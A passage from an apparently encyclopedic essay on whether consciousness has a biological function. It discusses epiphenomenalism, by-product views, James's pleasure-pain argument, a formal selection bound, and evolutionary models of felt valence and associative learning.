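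Godfrey-Smith, Millikan and others accept that biologists use both the historical and the causal-role concepts of function. Fitch and colleagues accept either as a starting point. But evidence for one kind of function may not support the other, so anyone who claims that consciousness has a function should say which kind they mean.

### Tinbergen's four questions

The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen argued in 1963 that understanding an animal's behaviour requires answers to four different questions. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, adapted them as follows:

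| | Present form | History |
|---|---|---|
| How it works in an individual | **Mechanism:** which neural mechanisms make an animal conscious? | **Development:** how does consciousness emerge and change over a lifetime? |
| Why a species has it | **Function:** what does consciousness do for an animal in its environment? | **Evolution:** which related species are also conscious? |

Cabral-Calderin and colleagues complain that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on mechanism. They also want answers about mechanism and function to fit together. As Fitch and colleagues note, only mammals have a neocortex. If consciousness depends on it, birds and fish are not conscious, and they must either be unable to do what consciousness does for mammals or do it in another way. If consciousness depends on the brainstem, which differs much less between species, most vertebrates are probably conscious,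 and consciousness should do something that frogs need too.

In this scheme, function concerns what a trait does now. Evidence that consciousness helps animals now would establish a causal-role function, but establishing a selected function would also require historical evidence.

Cabral-Calderin and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that consciousness has a significant function, because they think its study would otherwise lose contact with biology. This is a reason to look for a function, not evidence that one exists. Several arguments are meant to show that there may be none.

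### Zombies and epiphenomenalism

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. When hurt, it says "ouch" and intends to be more careful next time, but it feels nothing. Chalmers argued that because we can conceive of zombies, an account of what the brain does leaves experience unexplained.

The possibility of zombies is also a reason to think that experience makes no difference to behaviour. This claim is part of epiphenomenalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, people who hold this view think that the brain produces experiences and other mental events, but that these never affect anything physical in return. In 1874, T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work.

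Fitch and colleagues reply that if qualia have any function that nothing else performs, a creature without them could not do everything we do. For example, if an animal has to feel pain to learn to avoid the place where it was hurt, a zombie might pull its foot away from a thorn but would walk into the same bush the next day. They admit that people who think zombies are possible could accuse them of begging the question, since the thought experiment is meant to show that qualia are independent of behaviour.

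Their conditional claim is right, but experiments could not easily establish that the feeling itself matters. If animals learned to avoid the bush only when they were in pain, a defender of the zombie argument would say that the brain activity underlying the pain caused the learning. The thought experiment does not refute Fitch and colleagues either. Perhaps people can imagine a zombie only because they don't know enough about pain, as someone ignorant of chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen. Even if zombies are possible under other laws of nature, feelings may have effects under ours.

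A stronger claim for biology is that creatures in our own world could do everything we do without consciousness. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger defended a view of this kind, which they call conscious inessentialism, against Todd Moody in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995). Moody thought that zombies raised among us might learn to talk about consciousness, but that a world of only zombies would never have come up with the idea. If he was right, consciousness affects at least what people say, but that would not explain what it does for animals that can't talk, such as dogs. Flanagan and Polger thought their own view made it more pressing to explain why consciousness evolved.

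### Whether selection could favour a feeling

Philip Goff presses this point in Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*. His argument is roughly this:

1. Only an animal's behaviour matters to its survival, so selection acts only on behaviour.
2. For any useful behaviour that goes with consciousness, an unconscious mechanism could produce the same behaviour.
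3. So if physics settles what happens in the brain, it is a mystery why consciousness evolved.

Goff concludes that physics does not determine everything that happens, and that conscious organisms behave in ways nobody could predict from their chemistry, even in principle. If so, neuroscientists could find consciousness by looking for the brain processes that produce this behavior. The idea is testable, but nobody has found such a process.

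Selection could have favoured consciousness even if an unconscious system could, in principle, do everything a conscious one does. A mechanical pump could do anything a heart does, but it is no mystery why hearts evolved. Selection works on the variants that happen to arise. If the animals that learned best were the ones that felt pain, selection would have favoured them.

The first step is also slightly wrong, because what happens inside an animal can matter to selection without changing its behaviour. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) acknowledge in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that if two neural processes produce the same behaviour, selection will favour the one that uses less energy. Perhaps feeling is a way for a brain to do something using less energy.

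Robinson, Maley and Piccinini distinguish two readings of the claim that consciousness is an adaptation. On the strong reading, certain mental processes are impossible without consciousness. They think this is hard to defend, because people do a great deal unconsciously and machines keep getting better at tasks that require thought in humans. On the weak reading, animals as they evolved on Earth need consciousness for those processes, though other creatures might not. Similarly, organisms on Earth need DNA to reproduce, even if some other molecule could have served the same function. An evolutionary explanation needs only the weak reading.

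### Consciousness as a by-product

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini explore the possibility that consciousness evolved without being useful. They borrow the idea of a spandrel from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In a church, spandrels are the curved spaces between the arches that support a dome. Artists have decorated them, but they exist because a round dome can't rest on arches without leaving such spaces. Similarly, the eye has a blind spot because the optic nerve has to leave it somewhere, and the body has a navel because an embryo needs an umbilical cord.

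Consciousness might be a by-product of complex brains, or it might have spread by chance, as some eye colours and blood groups may have done. If it spread by chance, some people could lack it. They would still do everything that matters for survival, though they might differ from conscious people in biologically useless ways.

They offer three tests for whether a trait is a plausible by-product:

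- **It is not too harmful.** Suppose a species evolves useful horns that happen to be white, and the colour attracts predators. If the horns could be another colour, selection will eventually remove the white. If they have to be white, the colour will last only as long as the horns are worth the cost.
- **It lacks an obvious use, or a plausible route by which selection produced it, or both.** Robinson, Maley and Piccinini think that the best candidates lack both. They count consciousness among these, because nobody has given an uncontroversial account of either.
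- **There is some idea of what it is a by-product of.** They suggest that any large enough system of closely connected neurons might be conscious as a matter of natural law.

Consciousness passes these tests, but they are easy to pass. The second relies on the lack of an agreed explanation, which may only mean that biologists haven't found it yet, since they have often been slow to discover what an organ does. A guess is enough to pass the third.

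The best evidence against the by-product view, as Robinson, Maley and Piccinini present it, comes from people having complex partial seizures. Some can keep driving or playing the piano, apparently without consciousness, but they do so automatically and don't seem able to make important decisions or form new plans. Consciousness may therefore be necessary for these abilities. Robinson and colleagues reply that a seizure could disrupt consciousness and planning separately, or disrupt something that both depend on. This is a fair reply, and the same problem affects most comparisons between conscious and unconscious processing.

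The by-product view differs from epiphenomenalism. The human cortex is pinkish-grey, and its colour affects how it reflects light, but the colour is probably still a by-product because those effects are no use to anyone. Consciousness could similarly affect behaviour without doing any good. If consciousness had no effects at all, as epiphenomenalists believe, selection could not have favoured it, so an epiphenomenalist has to accept the by-product or accident view. Someone who accepts either of those views can still hold that consciousness has effects.

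Robinson, Maley and Piccinini also defend the by-product view by appealing to the intuition that an unconscious creature could perform any function that a conscious one performs. This repeats Goff's mistake, because consciousness could be performing a function even if something else could have performed it.

A by-product can also become useful later. Gould suggested that reading, though useful now, began as a by-product of large brains. On the causal-role account, consciousness could have a function today even if it arose as a by-product. Different parts of consciousness may also have different histories. In *Consciousness at sea* (2025), the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich allows that sensory experience might be an adaptation while feelings of good and bad are a by-product of it, or the other way round.

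### James's argument from pleasure and pain

Feelings of good and bad are the subject of the best-known evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism. William James set it out in 1890, and Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument* (William Robinson, not Zack Robinson, who wrote about spandrels), restates it in steps like these:

1. For the most part, beneficial things are pleasant and harmful things are unpleasant. Eating when hungry feels good, and burns and suffocation feel bad.
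2. If feelings affect behaviour, selection can explain this match. James wrote that an animal that loved suffocating would put its head in water and "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes".
3. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, nothing explains the match. Burns might as well be delightful.
4. So it is a better hypothesis that feelings affect behaviour.

The pleasure of getting drunk is an exception, but James thought that the exceptions concerned experiences that are not vital or not universal.

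*Quanta and Qualia* (2016) describes a strange consequence of the third step. If the laws of physics produce our behaviour and consciousness contributes nothing, we could escape from a tiger while conscious of nothing, or conscious only of the number of certain particles in our kneecaps.

Frank Jackson gave what became the standard reply in 1982, that selection favoured the brain states that make us avoid burns, and the pain is a by-product of those states. In *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (2019), the philosopher Alexander Klein answers that James had considered by-products and had good reasons for not counting pain among them. James thought the fear of heights was a by-product because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good, whereas the pains of injury are nearly universal and look well designed.

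Klein thinks they have two features that biologists still treat as signs of selection:

- **Complexity.** There are many kinds of pain, and they stand in a stable order. Almost everyone, in any culture, finds a broken leg worse than a pulled hair.
- **Precision.** Worse damage generally hurts more. The feelings also suit the need, so that a dehydrated person wants water and someone short of sodium craves salt.

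Before biologists had a good explanation of what the pecten does, they suspected for similar reasons that this intricate structure in birds' eyes was an adaptation.

An epiphenomenalist can accept all this and say that the complexity and precision belong to the brain. On this view, selection produced finely graded brain states, and feelings follow them by some regular law, as the sound of a whistle follows the pressure of the steam. That would explain why a broken leg feels more intense than a pulled hair, but not why either feels bad.

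Critics doubt that any other view can explain why harmful things feel unpleasant. Joseph Corabi points out, and William Robinson agrees, that people who think feelings are non-physical causes face the same difficulty. If burns felt delightful and the laws of nature made creatures run away from delight, those creatures would survive just as well as we do. Natural selection therefore explains why burns produce a feeling that makes us pull away, but not why that feeling is unpleasant.

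William Robinson argues that physicalists also have trouble explaining why unpleasant feelings go with avoidance. If unpleasantness is a type of brain activity, scientists would have to discover which type. As far as anyone can tell in advance, the activity that makes us pull away might have turned out to be pleasure. He still thinks James's argument places a burden on epiphenomenalists, who must either explain this match between feeling and behavior or show that their rivals can't.

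James's explanation depends on whether a feeling could be thoroughly unpleasant and still make everybody seek more of it. If it could, natural selection would not explain, on any view, why pleasant feelings tend to go with what is good for us and unpleasant ones with what is harmful. But agony that nobody minds and everybody pursues is hard to make sense of. If being unpleasant consists partly in making a creature want the feeling to stop, such agony is impossible and James's explanation works. Epiphenomenalists cannot use this answer, because it implies that feelings affect what creatures do.

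### A formal condition on selection

In *Qualia & Natural Selection*, Ryan Williams (2025) uses mathematics to ask when natural selection would change animals' feelings in a consistent way if it acted only on physical structure, such as how strongly their brains respond to injury.

He uses the Price equation, which biologists apply to any trait that varies in a population. Let q be a number that says how unpleasant an injury feels to an animal, and let w be the animal's fitness, meaning its number of offspring relative to the average. Then the change in the average value of q from one generation to the next is

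Δq̄ = Cov(w, q) + E[w Δq]

The first term is the covariance between fitness and feeling, which is positive if animals that feel more leave more offspring. The second is the average difference between parents and their offspring, due to mutation for example, with more weight for parents that have more offspring.

Let s be the strength of the brain's response. Williams measures how far s determines q by a quantity that he calls fidelity:

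ŝ = √(Var(E[q | s]) / Var(q))

This is 1 if the brain response fixes the feeling completely, and 0 if it tells us nothing about the average feeling. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Divide q into the part that s predicts and a remainder.
2. Assume that fitness has nothing to do with the remainder, because fitness and feeling are linked only through structure.
3. The covariance between fitness and feeling then comes entirely from the predictable part. No covariance can be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so |Cov(w, q)| ≤ ŝ √(Var(w) Var(q)).
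4. Dividing by the square root gives |ρ(w, q)| ≤ ŝ, where ρ is the correlation coefficient.

For instance, if the brain response accounts for a quarter of the variance in how unpleasant an injury feels, the fidelity is 0.5, and the correlation between fitness and unpleasantness cannot be stronger than 0.5. When mutation and similar changes have a much larger effect than ŝ, measured on the same scale, they overwhelm selection's effect on feelings. Williams calls this the qualitative selection limit. In a simulation with a fidelity of 0.006, the brain trait improved steadily over the generations while the feeling varied chaotically.

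Williams also derives a stricter bound, |ρ(w, q)| ≤ ŝ |ρ(w, s)|, which is not true in general. Let s be blood sugar, and suppose that too much and too little are equally harmful and feel equally bad. Fitness would then be closely correlated with unpleasantness, but it would have no overall correlation with blood sugar, because it falls when blood sugar is either too high or too low. The stricter bound wrongly implies that fitness has no correlation with unpleasantness either. The bound does hold if either average fitness or average feeling changes linearly with s.

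The first bound is sound, but it relies on large assumptions. Williams assumes that feelings exist and depend in some way on structure, and treats a feeling as a number that can be compared between animals. Nobody can measure that number, so nobody can calculate the fidelity for a real species. The second step also assumes that feelings have no influence of their own on fitness. The covariance can therefore be high even if feelings do nothing, just as a loud heartbeat might go with strong pumping and so with long life, and a high covariance would not give feelings a selected function.

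The result helps the epiphenomenalist answer part of James's argument. If feelings follow brain states faithfully, selection on brains will produce orderly feelings, including the precise grading that impressed Klein. But feelings would follow brain states just as faithfully under a law that made every injury exactly as pleasant as it is now unpleasant, so the mathematics does not explain why burns hurt.

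## Why explaining subjectivity is also a task for philosophy of biology

James, Jackson and Klein used concepts that philosophers of biology study, such as adaptation and by-product, to argue about pain. Some philosophers think that subjectivity, the fact that every experience belongs to a subject with a point of view, is also partly a topic for philosophy of biology. In *Health, consciousness, and the evolution of subjects*, Veit (2022) proposes to look at consciousness "through the lens of the philosophy of biology". In *Interlude*, a chapter of *The Science of Subjectivity*, Neisser (2015) explains that the first part of the book relies on philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and the second turns to philosophy of biology and the living body.

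The case for this move is a reconstruction, because its premises come from authors with different aims:

1. Subjectivity is a trait of organisms.
2. A model of what a trait does for organisms is a functional explanation.
3. Philosophers of biology work out the standards for functional explanations, such as how to tell a function from a by-product.
4. General philosophers of science work out the standards for models and tests of every kind.
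5. So a model of what subjectivity does for organisms has to meet both sets of standards.

Searle, Veit and others defend the first premise, and Grinde defends the second. The third describes what philosophers of biology have been doing since the 1970s. Negro and colleagues illustrate the fourth by applying ideas about models and testing to theories of consciousness. The conclusion would hold even if every existing model failed to meet the standards.

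### What biologists expect of an explanation

Schurger and Graziano complained that most theories describe consciousness without explaining it. Grinde (2023), in *Describing and explaining consciousness*, replied that their examples, such as gravity, suit physics, and that biologists explain differently. Biologists first ask what a feature contributes to survival and reproduction, because that contribution explains why selection favoured it. They then describe how it could plausibly have evolved.

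Grinde applies this to consciousness. Brains gather information and choose what to do. On Grinde's account, unconscious motives began to turn into feelings perhaps 300 million years ago, in the early amniotes (the group that now includes reptiles, birds and mammals). Feelings let these animals compare options on a common scale, by how good or bad each one felt. Grinde treats the workspace theory as complementary to this account, since it describes the neural side and the two can guide each other's research.

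Grinde's rule that biologists should begin by looking for a feature's role in survival is too strong. The navel is a biological feature, but it has no such role. Grinde himself doubts that consciousness has been a great evolutionary success, because apes are struggling and other hominins are extinct. That is weak evidence against a function, since a trait can help individuals outcompete others of their species even if the whole species later dies out. But consciousness might still be a by-product, so the first step should be to ask whether it has a function. Either way, explaining subjectivity is partly a task for philosophy of biology, because a claim that it is a by-product also has to meet that field's standards.

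Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, doubts that there is a clear answer to whether selection favoured consciousness or only certain abilities and the machinery behind them, which happen to come with consciousness. She calls the choice misleading because, in her view, nature favours neither. Some individuals die without outbreeding the others, and the result has been animals whose nervous systems make experience possible.

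The same reasoning would make it misleading to ask whether selection favoured hearts for pumping or for thumping. But Sober showed that this question has an answer, because only the pumping made a difference to survival. We can also ask whether the painfulness of pain made a difference to survival, although that question is much harder to answer.

Veit supports the argument with the history of biology. In his reply to critics, *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, he says that Darwin's successors transformed biology with tools that physicists and chemists do not use, namely the study of natural selection, the analysis of function and the comparison of related species. He argues that without these tools, consciousness science is in the position of biology before Darwin.

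The comparison is fair, but biologists before Darwin knew a good deal, as Harvey's work on the heart shows. Veit accepts that consciousness researchers who ignore evolution might similarly discover how human consciousness works. He thinks they would still misunderstand consciousness as a wider natural phenomenon, because they would mistake peculiarly human features for basic ones. Veit also disagrees with de Weerd and Dung (2025) on the separate question of how far evolutionary evidence can justify a particular hypothesis about consciousness.

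### Whether subjectivity is a trait of organisms

John Searle, in *Consciousness*, calls consciousness a biological phenomenon like any other, caused by processes in the brain. McGinn, in *Philosophy as Biology*, sums up this way of thinking by saying that organisms have consciousness "the way they have blood and bile". Searle adds that consciousness differs from other biological phenomena in having a first-person ontology. A pain exists only for whoever has it, whereas bile exists whether or not anyone experiences it.

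One can try to explain even this difference biologically. Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, argue that living things have individual bodies, and that an individual body eventually makes an individual perspective possible. They admit that appealing to life closes only part of the explanatory gap, since many living things are not conscious.

Wilson suggests that a conscious animal may also need a single nervous system and the ability to move as a whole, because pain is no use to an animal that can't get away from what causes it. She therefore thinks that corals, which are fixed to the sea floor, probably feel no pain. A moving animal also has to tell its own actions from things that happen to it. When a squirrel feels a branch shake, it needs to know whether it shook the branch itself, so that it knows what it can control. On this account, making this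 distinction is part of having a point of view, and corals don't need to make it because they stay in one place.

The word "subject" can cause confusion here. Veit takes up the biologist Richard Lewontin's remark that the organism is both the subject and the object of evolution. Lewontin meant that organisms help shape their own environments, not that they have experiences. A bacterium could be a subject in his sense and feel nothing. Neisser (2015), in *What subjectivity is not*, separates the problem of the first-person point of view from the problem of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The first premise is easier to defend for the point of view than for qualia, because biologists can study how an animal tells itself from its surroundings.

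Faye (2019), in *Subjectivity in a biological perspective*, denies that experiences have felt qualities. On Faye's view, the redness we see belongs to the tomato as we experience it, not to the experience. If so, there are no felt qualities whose function we could explain, but the tomato still looks a certain way from where a particular animal stands. Pain is a harder case for this view, because it is less obvious which object the hurting would belong to.

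Panpsychists reject the first premise because they think consciousness is everywhere. In 1996, for instance, Chalmers suggested that even a thermostat might have experiences. Wilson replies that it would be astonishing if consciousness turned up in things that could not use it. But rocks have weight without using it, so this reply works only if panpsychists are wrong that consciousness is a basic feature of matter.

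Wilson's remarks about weight contain a better reply. Natural selection did not produce weight, since everything with mass has it, but selection did produce the particular weights of elephants and mice, and biologists can ask how each animal uses its size. Likewise, even if experience were everywhere, selection could have shaped features of animal experience, such as a single point of view that takes in the whole body. A panpsychist can therefore accept the argument if its first premise is about animal subjectivity.

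A dualist, who thinks that experience is not physical, can accept it too, provided that experiences affect what animals do. If they don't, as epiphenomenalists think, models of the function of subjectivity will fail, but we should still judge those models by the same standards.

Functionalists raise a different problem, because on their view machines could be conscious too. But the premise doesn't restrict subjectivity to organisms. Philosophers of biology can ask what subjectivity does for organisms even if machines also have it, just as they can ask what flight does for birds even though aircraft also fly.

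The line between functionalism and biological views is also less sharp than it looks. Searle compared consciousness with digestion, which is something the stomach does. Chandaria and colleagues point out that one can read this view as functionalism about organisms, because a different material might in principle have the same causal powers. If consciousness requires a biological style of organisation, functionalists would have to study organisms to find out what a machine would need to copy to be conscious.

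### Whether a function can explain a feeling

If we knew that pain evolved because it protects injured animals, we could explain why animals still feel pain, but perhaps not why the state that protects them hurts. According to this objection, a functional model meant to explain subjectivity leaves it out.

Grinde answers that consciousness may not be so special. Bees signal where food is, and salmon find their way back to the river where they were born. Biologists know what these abilities are for and have a rough idea of the neural mechanisms, and they do not think a metaphysical mystery remains. Grinde suspects that the hard problem comes from our deep interest in experience combined with our ignorance of how it works.

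The comparison with salmon assumes what it needs to show. Everything we still want to know about salmon concerns how they do something, but Chalmers argues that a question about pain would remain even after we had answered every question of that kind about it. Grinde grants that if this obstacle is real, neurobiology will fall short.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) gives a bolder answer. It accepts Chalmers's point about functions such as vision but makes an exception for feeling, which it treats as something an organism does and as conscious by its nature. On this view, explaining how an organism feels also explains an experience.

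Suppose a researcher describes a mechanism that registers how badly an animal's needs are going unmet and changes its priorities accordingly. We can still ask whether this mechanism feels anything or only regulates behaviour. The paper accepts that some emotional functions need not involve consciousness, so it needs a way to tell which ones do. However, it says that its main argument does not depend on assuming that some emotional functions can occur without consciousness.

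Kleiner points out that Chalmers's argument for an explanatory gap is weaker if scientists can explain things in ways other than by structure and function. But a model of what subjectivity does for an animal is a functional explanation, so Kleiner's point does not directly defend it against Chalmers's argument.

The best reply accepts most of the objection. Knowing that the heart pumps blood doesn't tell us how heart muscle contracts, but the functional explanation is still useful. The reconstructed argument is about which standards apply to a model of what subjectivity does, and it doesn't imply that such a model will close the gap. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith similarly aims to narrow the gap without settling the issue.

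The function of an experience may also explain part of what it is like, as well as why it persisted through evolution. Pain usually seems to be somewhere, such as in the left hind foot. A pain that seemed to be nowhere in particular would do little to help an animal protect an injury, because the animal would not know which foot to keep weight off. The function of pain could therefore explain why pains seem to have locations, which is part of what they are like for the animal.

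### Whether the two disciplines are really different

Since philosophy of biology is part of philosophy of science, a critic could say that placing a model in both adds nothing, just as calling a sparrow an animal adds nothing to calling it a bird. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009), many topics in philosophy of biology are familiar from general philosophy of science, such as whether scientists look for laws. Even functional explanation is not studied only by philosophers of biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel offered accounts of it in the 1960s.

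Learning that an animal is a bird is informative if we knew only that it was an animal. The argument is meant to be informative in the same way, by showing that a model of subjectivity has to meet the specific standards of philosophy of biology as well as the general standards of philosophy of science. More accurately, explaining subjectivity is a task for general philosophy of science and, in particular, philosophy of biology.

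The standards specific to philosophy of biology add something. Negro and colleagues list four ways in which philosophers of science can help consciousness researchers: clarifying what needs explaining, examining how theories relate to models, judging whether a theory is scientific, and comparing theories. None of these concerns what consciousness does for an organism, so a researcher could follow all of this advice and still mistake a by-product for a function.

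The general standards of explanation can also fit biology badly, as Hempel's deductive model does. From the fact that a dog is alive, we can deduce that something circulates its blood, but not that this is a heart, because a mechanical pump would also work. Similarly, we might deduce that a dog with an injured leg needs something to keep it off that leg, but not that it needs pain.

The selected-effect account avoids this problem because it refers to what earlier hearts did. Brigandt says in *Explanation in Biology* that philosophers of biology moved away from the deductive model mainly by trying to capture how biologists actually reason.

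In *Inner Presence*, Revonsuo (2006) agrees that research on consciousness should be biological above all, but he places the problem in the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain gives rise to the mind, rather than the philosophy of biology. He proposes to start from the assumption that consciousness is a real biological phenomenon inside the brain, and by "real" he means partly that it has causal powers of its own.

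Neuroscience is well suited to questions about how the brain produces experience, but neuroscientists studying living people cannot easily find out what selection favoured in human ancestors. Revonsuo also assumes from the start that epiphenomenalism is false, whereas anyone who claims that subjectivity has a function has to argue that it has effects.

Philosophers of biology are not necessarily helping with this task already. *Biology needs philosophy, but what philosophy?* says that philosophy of biology has contributed much less to biology than it could. It attributes this to biologists not knowing what philosophy offers, most philosophers not knowing enough biology, and the norms of philosophy encouraging work that biologists have no use for. A model of subjectivity may belong partly to philosophy of biology even if a zoologist does all the work on it.

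### A worked example: pain and an injured limb

Suppose somebody claims that felt pain keeps an injured animal from using its limb. Wilson mentions that crustaceans favour their wounded limbs, and limping dogs are a familiar sight. The claim concerns the days after the injury. It does not concern the first moment, because people pull a hand away from a flame by reflex, before they feel any pain. To assess the claim, we would have to answer several kinds of question:

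| Who works on it | Questions |
|---|---|
| General philosophers of science | What would count as evidence that the animal feels pain? If a prediction fails, which assumption should we give up? Could the claim pass the test even if it were false? |
| Philosophers of biology | Does "function" mean a past benefit or a present one? What should we compare felt pain with? Is limping in crabs and dogs one inherited trait, or did it evolve twice? When is pain a malfunction? |
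| Biologists, by experiment and observation | Do injured animals rest the limb, and for how long? Do they heal better if they do? What happens when a drug blocks the pain? |
| Philosophers of mind | Why does the state hurt at all? |

A biologist can use survival rates to show that resting an injured limb benefits an animal, but these rates don't show whether feeling pain contributes to that benefit. Suppose that 60% of injured animals survive if they keep using the limb. If they rest it, 90% heal, but 5% of those starve because they find less food, so about 86% survive. Selection would favour resting, and field studies could check the figures. But the figures would be the same if an unfelt signal kept the animals off the limb.

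To attribute the advantage to pain, we have to compare pain with something else that could have made the animals rest. Suppose the alternative is a reflex that locks the limb, and that in one case in five a predator appears and catches every animal that cannot run. Survival with the reflex would fall to about 68%. An animal that felt pain could still run because its fear would outweigh the pain, as Grinde's idea of a common currency suggests, so most such animals would keep their advantage.

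The claim that feelings were selected for weighing injury against danger requires only that feelings did this weighing in the animals' ancestors and that the other variants that actually arose did worse. It can be true even if an unfelt system might do the weighing equally well. Philosophers of biology can identify the variants that actually arose as the relevant comparison, but only evidence about the animals can show how those variants fared.

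An experiment on living animals raises different difficulties. A researcher could inject a local anaesthetic into an animal's injured limb and see whether the animal starts to use it again. If it did, that would be weak evidence for the claim, because the anaesthetic blocks the signals of damage as well as the feeling. The animal would also start using the limb if unfelt signals had been stopping it, so the test would not be severe by Mayo's standard. A better test would use a drug that people report dulls the feeling but leaves their reflexes intact. The researcher would then have to assume that the drug works the same way in a dog or a crab, and a failed prediction might count against that assumption instead of the claim.

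The meaning of "function" also affects what the experiment could show. A laboratory dog whose keepers feed it and treat its wounds may gain nothing by resting an injured leg. If "function" means a present benefit to the dog, the pain might have none, but selection could still have favoured pain because it made animals rest injured limbs. Veit counts chronic pain as an unhealthy kind of experience. Anyone who agrees needs an idea of what pain is supposed to do, and experiments alone don't provide one.

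In Scientific American, the panpsychist Philip Goff recommends a simpler division of labour. He thinks experiments cannot explain why brain activity goes with consciousness, so philosophers should take that question while scientists study the brain. This may be right for the last row of the table. For the other rows, philosophers and scientists cannot work separately. For example, a researcher who gives an injured crab a painkiller has to decide what to compare felt pain with before the result can show what the pain does.

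## Models of what subjective experience does for animals

Testing what pain does for a crab requires a proposal about what feelings do for animals. Philosophers and biologists have made several. The five discussed here start from different problems, and not all of them give experience a function.

### Veit: feelings as a common currency

Walter Veit argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Adaptive Behavior* (2024) that animals that felt more did better than competitors that felt less because consciousness enables an animal to respond to "pathological complexity". Life-history theorists study how organisms divide their time and energy between growing, surviving and reproducing, and they assume that each species has a best strategy for doing so. Veit counts any departure from that strategy as pathological, such as a failing organ or a habit of ignoring predators, unless it is due to chance.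 Pathological complexity is the complexity of the challenges a species faces in carrying out its best strategy.

Trees face such challenges too, but according to Veit, animals differ in having to choose between actions. A tree can grow roots and repair its bark at the same time, but an animal cannot graze while it runs away. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals evolved new limbs and so had more actions to choose between. An animal with three possible actions has 81 possible sequences of four actions (3⁴), and one with ten has 10,000 (10⁴).

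Veit, like Grinde, thinks that felt valence, the felt goodness or badness of a state, made these choices manageable by giving animals a common currency. The physiologist Michel Cabanac had earlier proposed that pleasure plays this role. In an invented example, a small animal can either feed or hide. If it feeds, it has a 1% chance of being caught when no predator seems to be near and a 20% chance when one does. If it hides, it has a 2% chance of starving when well fed and a 30% chance when hungry.

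| Situation | Survival if it feeds | Survival if it hides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fed, no sign of a predator | 99% | 98% | Feed |
| Well fed, predator near | 80% | 98% | Hide |
| Hungry, no sign of a predator | 99% | 70% | Feed |
| Hungry, predator near | 80% | 70% | Feed |

The animal cannot work out these percentages. But if hunger and fear feel bad in proportion to the risks, it can choose well by acting on the worse feeling. In the last row, a hunger of 30 outweighs a fear of 20. Suppose the animal has also hurt its leg, and walking on it to feed adds a separate 15% risk of death. Its chance of surviving if it feeds falls to 68% (0.80 × 0.85), so it should hide. It doesn't need a new rule to account for the injury, because a pain of 15 and a fear of 20 together outweigh the hunger.

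By "function" Veit means the reason that conscious animals had higher fitness than their competitors, which is a selected-effect function. He denies that consciousness has only one, because it varies in several ways. He adapts a scheme of five dimensions that Birch, Schnell and Clayton published in 2020, and suggests a group of animals in which to study each:

| Dimension | What varies | Animals to study |
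|---|---|---|
| Sensory experience | How richly the animal perceives things | Snails and slugs |
| Evaluative experience | How good or bad things feel | Insects |
| Experience of a self | How far the animal experiences itself as distinct from its surroundings | Octopuses |
| Unity over time | Whether moments join up into a flow | Crows and ravens, which hide food for later |
| Unity at one time | Whether the animal has one field of experience or several | Fish and reptiles, whose brain halves have few connections |

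Veit argues that evaluative experience came first. The two kinds of unity are ways of organising experiences, so the experiences must already exist. Animals could perceive things, and tell themselves from their surroundings, without feeling anything. He thinks evaluation leaves less to explain, because the point of a feeling is that something matters to the animal. *The Explanandum* (Veit 2023) also describes experiments for comparing animals on these dimensions.

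The argument is weakest in the step from a common currency to a felt one, because the calculation would give the same result if the signals were unfelt, as with the injured limb. Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, notes that all living things value some conditions over others, much as all of them sense their surroundings, so valuation alone cannot mark the start of experience. Veit admits that conscious evaluation is hard to separate from unconscious evaluation, and that pathological complexity has no mathematical measure yet.

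### Ginsburg and Jablonka: learning as a marker

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka start from a different problem, which is how to tell when consciousness had fully evolved. They borrow a method from Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. First they list capacities that they take to be jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness, and then they look for one ability that an animal could have only if it had all of them. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* gives their list:

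- **Unification and differentiation.** The animal combines features into a whole and can still tell them apart.
- **Global accessibility and broadcast.** Many processes in the brain can use the same information.
- **Temporal depth.** Information lasts long enough for the animal to connect events.
- **Flexible value attribution.** Things can become good or bad for the animal through experience.
- **Attention.** The animal selects some information over the rest.
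- **Mapping.** It represents its body and its surroundings.
- **Goal-directed voluntary behaviour.** It acts to bring about results.
- **Distinguishing self from other.** It does this from a point of view.

The ability they chose is unlimited associative learning. An animal with a simpler kind of learning might connect one smell with food. An animal capable of unlimited associative learning can connect food with a new combination of features, such as a blue flower with a certain smell beside a wall, and can build on what it has learned. If it always passes a fallen log before reaching the flower, it will start to value the log. Ten features that can each be present or absent make 1,023 combinations, far too many for natural selection to have prepared an animal for each one. To learn in this way, the animal must bind features together, remember the log until it reaches the flower, and revise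 what it values.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call unlimited associative learning a transition marker. Ginsburg and Jablonka find it in vertebrates, in some arthropods such as bees, and in cephalopods such as octopuses. According to Closer To Truth's *Ginsburg and Jablonka's Associative Learning During Evolution*, they think associative learning drove the diversification of animals in the Cambrian.

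A marker of consciousness is evidence that an animal is conscious, but it doesn't show what consciousness does for the animal. In *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) also make a claim about selection, that this kind of learning drove the evolution of consciousness. But selection might have favoured the learning, with feeling as a by-product. A later restatement, *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, describes consciousness as a mode of being that evolved after life and nervous systems. If so, consciousness is more like being alive than like a heart. It is odd to ask what being alive is for, although the parts of a living thing have functions.

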